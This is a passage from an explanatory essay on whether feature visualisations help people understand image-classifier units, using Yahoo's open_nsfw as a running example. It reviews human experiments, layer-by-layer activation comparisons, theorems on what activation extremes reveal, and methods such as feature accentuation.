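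Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy with synthetic pictures. Confident answers were more often correct than unsure ones on almost every network when participants saw real reference images, but on two networks at most when they saw synthetic pictures. So if a viewer finds one of Goh's pictures convincing, that is weak evidence that they understand what open_nsfw responds to.

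### Right answers by elimination

Even the scores for photographs may overstate how well people understand a unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, point out that a participant in the two-image task can answer by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show maize, and one of the two new photographs also shows maize, the participant can choose the other without knowing what the unit detects.

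To measure this, they replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which should reveal almost nothing about it, and kept the weakly activating references. On ResNet-50, 62 participants still chose correctly in 60 per cent of the trials. On a vision transformer, 46 participants did so in 53.6 per cent. Both figures are significantly above 50 per cent.

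The correction changes comparisons between networks. ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent in the 2023 study and the transformer 80, but the transformer is ahead once each score is measured from its own baseline. The correction matters less for the comparison between synthetic pictures and photographs. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, participants still did better with photographs when they saw only strongly activating references, so using weakly activating references to rule out answers cannot fully explain the advantage of photographs.

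Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that, unlike a choice between two images, participants could not solve by elimination. In the first, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active. In the second, they described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and the analysis covered 377 people. Clicks were scored on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the best possible click. The median score was 86 for an ordinary supervised transformer and 79.7 for CLIP, the kind of network that LAION's safety classifier builds on. DINOv2, a large general-purpose model, had the lowest median, 71, even though participants were most confident about their descriptions of its features.

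People can evidently learn something about features in modern networks. But participants always saw a synthetic MACO picture together with nine photographs and their heat maps, so the experiment did not isolate the MACO picture's contribution. Showing half the participants the same material without that picture would do so.

### The case for synthetic pictures

Researchers who use feature visualisation can accept most of these results and still defend it as a way to find hypotheses, which other experiments then confirm or reject. Borowski and colleagues describe this as a "natural science" approach, in which researchers study one network at length and make claims about it that later evidence could overturn. A forced choice lasting a few seconds doesn't measure how well a picture helps researchers find hypotheses.

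Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) give the example of a feather detector. The photographs that most activate it probably all show birds, so a viewer cannot tell whether it responds to feathers, beaks, claws or the background. A synthetic picture with feathers but no bird would suggest feathers, and one could check this by running photographs of feather pillows through the network.

The covering experiment is some evidence against this argument, since it was designed so that this kind of knowledge would help, and synthetic pictures gave no advantage. But in many photographs its squares were too large to separate a feather from the wing around it. A fairer test would let participants choose or edit the region, or ask them to predict the response to feathers and beaks shown separately.

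Defenders, including Olah and colleagues in 2017, also recommend looking at synthetic pictures and real examples together, so that viewers can check each against the other. In the covering experiment, one group saw five photographs and four synthetic pictures, and did no better than the groups that saw only one kind. This is the only direct test of the combination among these studies, and it used a task in which nothing helped much. The combination might help more in the two-image task, but people who see only photographs already reach about 90 per cent accuracy there in the laboratory, which leaves less room for improvement.

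Another argument for synthesis is that it can reveal features nobody thought to look for, such as the arms on the dumbbells. A viewer may pay no attention to arms in photographs of dumbbells because they look normal there, but an arm is hard to overlook in a picture that the network's gradient produced from noise. Participants in the forced-choice experiments could not make such discoveries, because the researchers chose the units and the photographs for them.

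Goh's landscapes, which suggested that open_nsfw treats only a narrow range of pictures as safe, are a weaker example. If landscapes really do score lowest, someone might have had the same idea after running a large, varied set of photographs through the model and looking at the lowest scores. Compton arrived at the red-lips hypothesis from existing photographs. Synthesis is one source of hypotheses, but these cases don't show that it is a better source than sorting photographs by score.

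A hypothesis based on these pictures still needs testing, because people in the human studies drew wrong conclusions from synthetic pictures in about a third of the online trials and were often unaware of it. Goh's deserts, for instance, support only a guess about open_nsfw until someone tests the network on real photographs of dunes, even if many viewers find the guess plausible.

### Photographs to stand in for Yahoo's

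The experiments suggest that anyone who wants to understand a unit in open_nsfw should begin with the photographs that activate it most. Yahoo's own photographs would be the natural choice, but the company never released them.

Borowski and colleagues took their photographs from ImageNet's validation set, so the photographs do not have to be ones that the network was trained on. But the validation and training sets came from the same source and covered the same 1,000 classes, which made the validation photographs very good substitutes. None of these studies measured how far the advantage shrinks when the photographs come from somewhere else. Researchers could measure this by repeating the two-image task on an ImageNet network with reference photographs from a different collection.

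ImageNet is the obvious substitute collection for studying many inner units of open_nsfw, because the network learned to classify it before Yahoo's engineers fine-tuned it. But ImageNet could mislead people about the NSFW output. In an invented example, explicit photographs give an NSFW logit of 9, swimwear 5, dunes 4 and street scenes −2. In a collection with no explicit photographs, the nine highest-scoring images would all show swimwear, and the unit would look like a swimwear detector. If pornography were added, explicit images would fill the top nine places. Neither list would include the dunes, which a developer worried about false alarms most needs to know about.

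Ranking images within categories solves part of this problem. If a researcher ranks landscapes, portraits, sports photographs and paintings separately, the dunes rank at the top of the landscapes. But someone still has to think of the right categories in advance.

The size of the image collection also matters. The nine strongest images out of 50,000, the size of ImageNet's validation set, are the top 0.018 per cent. Riccio and colleagues' 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit are more relevant, but the top nine would be the top 0.3 per cent and would probably be less extreme. Larger collections of pornography raise the ethical concerns that kept Leu and colleagues from downloading one, and asking participants to study them would raise more.

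Researchers could test people's predictions without asking them to judge explicit photographs. They could show one group Goh's landscapes and hidden-shape pictures, and another group ordinary photographs that open_nsfw scores high or low. Both groups would then see pairs of harmless photographs, such as a dune and a canyon or two portraits, and say which one the classifier scores higher. This would directly measure whether the synthetic pictures help people predict false alarms.

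Synthesis with hand-written priors does not need a substitute collection. If many of Yahoo's pornographic images carried a website's logo and the network learned to respond to it, a substitute collection without that logo could not reveal this. Gradient ascent might produce something like the logo, because the information is in the weights.

An experiment could test whether synthetic pictures help people notice an unexpected feature that a classifier has learned. Researchers could train a classifier on photographs after secretly adding a small mark to those in one class. One group of people would see synthetic pictures of that class, and the other would see the highest-scoring images from a collection without the mark. Both groups would list what they thought the classifier responded to, and the researchers would count how many people in each group mentioned the mark.

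## Whether a network processes optimised images as it does photographs

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Don't trust your eyes* that people may have found optimised images a poor guide in the human experiments because the network processes them differently from photographs. They compared the activations that the two kinds of image cause inside a network. They also proved that, for most kinds of function, the image with the highest activation reveals very little about the response to any other image.

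Both results are relevant to Goh's pictures. A score near 1 describes only the output of open_nsfw. The earlier layers may have detected the same skin, limbs and outlines that they detect in photographs, or something else that happens to produce the same output.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Suppose a unit in the last layer responds to cats. If an image optimised to activate that unit contains what the network uses to recognise cats, it should also activate the paw and ear detectors that cat photographs activate in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1, using images made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method. They chose last-layer units because each belongs to a known class, whereas the meaning of an inner unit is uncertain.

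At every layer, they correlated the activations caused by one image with those caused by another. The pairs were two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, or a photograph and an optimised image of its class. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the activations from weakest to strongest. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

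If $r_S$, $r_D$ and $r_V$ are the average correlations for same-class photographs, different-class photographs and optimised images, the reported similarity is

$$\frac{r_V - r_D}{r_S - r_D}$$

With invented values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.35, the similarity is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The similarity is 1 if an optimised cat resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

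The similarity stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and began to rise only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues would accept differences in edges and colours, but they argue that a useful picture should match photographs in the middle and later layers, which detect complex shapes and parts of objects.

The late rise in similarity is weaker evidence of a match than it looks. Gradient ascent directly increases the activation of a last-layer unit, so the layers just before it must respond somewhat as they do to a cat. Geirhos and colleagues also warn that similar late activations can come from different earlier ones.

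The comparison covered only ten classes, with ten optimised images each, and a sample of the possible pairs. A full comparison across the network's 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

The rescaling also hides the size of the difference between $r_S$ and $r_D$. Activations in the earliest layers depend on where the edges fall, so those for two cat photographs may be hardly more alike than those for a cat and a pizza. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where $r_S$ and $r_D$ differed by less than 0.01, but a layer with a difference of 0.02 would still count as much as one with a difference of 0.3. The low values in the middle layers are therefore more informative than those in the earliest layers.

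A reviewer asked whether optimised images fail the check simply because they are unlike the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the photograph baselines with ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, and NINCO, which contains only objects from outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, same-class photographs in these collections still resembled each other more than optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs. Moderate unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, though optimised images may be much further from the training photographs than NINCO is.

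A more direct control would compare cat photographs with paintings of cats that the network classifies correctly. If the paintings also scored near 0 in the middle layers, low similarity alone would not rule out a picture as an explanation.

InceptionV1 is an old network, but *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two current image networks, nearly blank optimised images can match a target as well as real photographs do, though the networks apparently process them differently.

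Anyone with suitable photographs could run the check on open_nsfw, comparing Goh's explicit pictures with pornographic photographs and his landscapes with photographs of landscapes. The whole "safe" class would be a poor baseline because its images, which range from tax forms to giraffes, have little in common, so $r_S$ would barely exceed $r_D$. Goh's pictures might score higher than those from the 2017 method because his generator learned from photographs, but some of the similarity would then come from the generator.

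A picture could pass the check and still be inaccurate. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs all show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the unit does not respond to the cow.

### What the highest and lowest points determine

The theoretical part treats a unit as a function $f$. Its input $x$ is an image, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and its output is also a number between 0 and 1. Geirhos and colleagues define a visualisation generously, as

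$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\ x_{\max},\ f_{\min},\ f_{\max})$$

It contains the images with the lowest and highest activations, together with those activations. The definition assumes that the search finds the true extremes, which gradient ascent on a deep network cannot guarantee.

A *decoder* $D$ is any rule, whether a person's judgement or a program, that uses these four items to predict $f$ for every image. The decoder's error is the largest gap between its prediction and the true value of $f$ on any image.

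A decoder can always predict the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for every image, without using the two images. Its error is then at most half the range.

The main theorem states that, for several broad classes of function, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder and every $f$ in such a class, the class contains another function $f'$ with the same visualisation for which

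$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \ \ge\ \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof uses two activation functions of a single number $x$, both equal to 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. One stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises linearly to 1. The other reaches 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. Both fit the same visualisation, so a decoder has to make the same prediction for both. At $x = 0.5$ the true values are 0 and 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

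A second theorem covers the easier task of deciding whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The extremes usually don't determine that either.

| What one knows about the function | Do its extremes determine its behaviour elsewhere? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| It is a neural network, even one that minimises its expected error on some distribution of data | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No |
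| It only rises or only falls as the inputs increase | No |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No, though the guaranteed worst error is a quarter of the range instead of half |
| It has a known limit on its steepness | Only partly, and only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | In some cases |
| It is a weighted sum of one input, plus a constant | Yes |
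| It is constant | Yes |

The two-pixel unit from earlier, with weights (3, −1), shows how a weighted sum can fail. Its activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is $(3x_1 - x_2 + 1)/4$. A second unit, with weights (1, −3), has the rescaled activation $(x_1 - 3x_2 + 3)/4$. Both units reach 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and both fall to 0 when the colours are swapped. But when both pixels are white, the first unit gives 0.75 and the second gives 0.25.

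If the pixel values have no limits, the length penalty from the earlier example makes each picture proportional to its unit's weights, so the pictures distinguish the two units. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make weighted sums predictable in this way, but a deep network is not a weighted sum.

The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show that the picture of any particular unit is misleading. Participants in the human experiments did better than chance, which is possible if their guesses suit the functions that training tends to produce. But Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance which units such guesses work for. Nobody knows how often training produces units with misleading pictures, although the functions in the proofs are simple enough for a network to learn.

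Photographs have the same problem, since two functions can agree on the ten photographs with the highest activations and differ on the rest. The practical remedy is to test more images. Anyone who can compute open_nsfw's gradient can also run the classifier on a disputed photograph, so they don't have to predict its score from other images alone.

### A filter with a threshold of 0.8

Suppose $x$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of some feature a photograph contains. Filter A scores the photograph $x$ and filter B scores it $x^{10}$. Both scores are highest at $x = 1$, so activation maximisation produces the same picture for both filters.

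| Amount of the feature, $x$ | Filter A's score | Filter B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.107 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.349 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.817 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a website removes everything that scores 0.8 or more, filter A removes photographs from $x = 0.8$ upwards and filter B only from about 0.978. Filter A would therefore remove a photograph of a swimmer at $x = 0.9$, but filter B would not. Someone who had correctly identified the filters' feature from the optimised image would still not know whether a given filter would remove the photograph.

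The two filters rank all photographs in the same order, and lowering filter B's threshold to 0.107 would make their decisions identical. They differ only in how quickly the score rises, which can be measured by scoring photographs with intermediate amounts of the feature. Yahoo essentially recommended this when it told developers to choose a threshold from the results on their own test set.

Disputed moderation decisions mostly concern photographs that score near the classifier's threshold, whereas gradient ascent on the NSFW logit can produce an image that scores far above it.

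Saving the image as soon as its score passes 0.8 might not help. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation at activations typical of photographs, the images were hard to interpret. An image optimised from random noise until it just reaches 0.8 may also have little in common with a beach photograph that scores 0.8.

### Super-stimuli

Optimised images often score well above any photograph in a collection. White's tick print, which outscored photographs of ticks, is an example of such a super-stimulus. Bladon and Bent (2026) measured the effect in a model of the human brain in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*.

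TRIBE v2 uses the activations of a video network to predict the brain activity a scanner would record. Bladon and Bent used gradient ascent to find still images that raise predicted activity more in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, than in the rest of the cortex. They used no generator network that could have supplied facial features.

| Image | Predicted activity in the face region |
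|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The optimised image activated the modelled region about four times as strongly as the photograph did. The comparison involves only one photograph and one drawing, which Bladon and Bent include to give a sense of scale, and another portrait might score higher. They did not show any images to people in a scanner, so the result describes the model's predictions and may not hold for brains.

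All five runs produced face-like content, such as eyes, noses and the outline of a jaw, but Bladon and Bent replaced one image in the published grid with the clearest face they had obtained. The image with the highest predicted activity was not clearly the most face-like, so they recommend inspecting several runs instead of choosing by activation. A colour version reached almost the same activity as the grey one, 0.343, partly through fine texture that has no obvious connection with faces.

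Bladon and Bent warn against inferring what a region "really encodes" from such extremes. An invented nudity classifier shows one reason. Its NSFW logit is $3\sqrt{s} + t$, where $s$ is the amount of bare skin and $t$ the amount of some curved shape. The logit rises with skin at a rate of $3/(2\sqrt{s})$ and with the shape at a constant rate of 1. In a photograph with $s = 0.25$, adding a little skin raises the logit three times as much as adding the same amount of the shape. At $s = 9$, far beyond any photograph, it raises the logit only half as much. From there, gradient ascent will mostly add the shape, although skin has more influence on the logit in the photographs that people upload.

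### Making the pictures more reliable

Geirhos and colleagues write that feature visualisation is a useful tool for analysing what a network represents, but they recommend it for exploring hypotheses, not confirming them. They advise combining it with photographs and other methods, and running their layer-by-layer check on any new method. They also found that someone with access to a model can alter its visualisations while its accuracy barely changes, so the pictures are unsuitable as the only evidence in an outside audit.

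The most direct published reply, *Feature Accentuation* (2024), accepts that conventional visualisations fail the check and proposes a version that starts from a photograph. If $x_0$ is the photograph, $a(x)$ the activation under study and $h(x)$ the list of activations in an early layer, the method maximises

$$a(x) - \lambda\,\lVert h(x) - h(x_0)\rVert$$

The penalty keeps the network's early response to the image close to its response to the photograph. A penalty on pixel differences worked less well, because it produced faint patterns spread over the whole image.

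With a moderate penalty, the accentuated images passed a version of the check that averages the correlations over all layers, resembling photographs of the class more than those photographs resembled each other. This is partly a result of the method, which starts with a photograph and penalises departures from it. But starting with a photograph was not enough on its own, since without the penalty the images drifted towards conventional visualisations.

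The method can also help explain individual mistakes. In one example, a network classified a barber's shop as a truck, and the accentuated image suggested that the network had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the side of the vehicle. In a small test with unusual images, people who saw accentuated images predicted the network's response correctly in 58.4 per cent of trials, against 55.9 per cent for those who saw the top photographs. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage, but the difference is small compared with the standard errors of about 5 percentage points.

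Accentuating the swimmer's photograph would exaggerate whatever raises the NSFW logit in pictures close to it. The result is more relevant to the disputed decision than a picture optimised from noise, but it could still mislead, because the method can add things that were never there. When the researchers pushed a photograph of an iguana towards "school bus", bus-like elements appeared, although the network had detected none in the original. They therefore combine the method with an attribution map that hides changes in regions that did not matter for the original photograph. They also acknowledge that the penalty may keep the image from showing a misleading cue that lies far from the photograph.

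VITAL, the method that matches activations to those of reference photographs, goes further in giving up maximisation. Görgün and colleagues asked a ResNet-50 to classify pictures made from its own output units. It assigned 99.9 per cent of VITAL's pictures to the intended class, but only 29 per cent of MACO's, even though MACO had maximised the logit for that class. A high logit does not guarantee the right answer if the picture raises another class's logit further. (Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognised most MACO pictures from a similar network, so the low figure may depend on the settings.)

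They also mapped the activations in the last hidden layer for five dog breeds. VITAL's pictures fell among the photographs of the right breed, while those from Fourier-based methods clustered far from any photograph. That layer is near the end of the network, where even the older pictures did better on Geirhos and colleagues' check than they did elsewhere. It is hard to predict how VITAL's pictures would do on that check in the middle layers, because VITAL matches how strongly each channel responds but not where, and the check compares activations position by position.

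The diffusion method of Zhou and colleagues could help study a threshold directly, because it lets the experimenter choose the average activation of the images it samples. Setting that average to a logit difference of 1.4 would produce images around open_nsfw's 0.8 threshold, though some could still fall well above or below it. Zhou and colleagues also point out that when researchers collect all images above a cut-off, most tend to lie only just above it. They treat this as a bias because such images are poor examples of what a feature responds to most strongly. The same images are useful for studying a moderation filter, since people are most likely to dispute their removal.

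Another possibility is to change the networks themselves. Geirhos and colleagues' theory suggests that simpler functions should be easier to understand from their extremes, so they checked whether simplicity correlated with how well people had understood 84 units of InceptionV1 in earlier tests. For each unit, they started the ascent from photographs that already activated it strongly and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. People understood units better when the gradient turned less at the beginning, with a correlation of −0.36. The correlation was weaker over the whole ascent, and a different measure of straightness showed no link. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. A stronger test would be to train two otherwise identical networks, one with a penalty on sharp turns in the gradient, and compare how well people predict each network's responses from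 its pictures.
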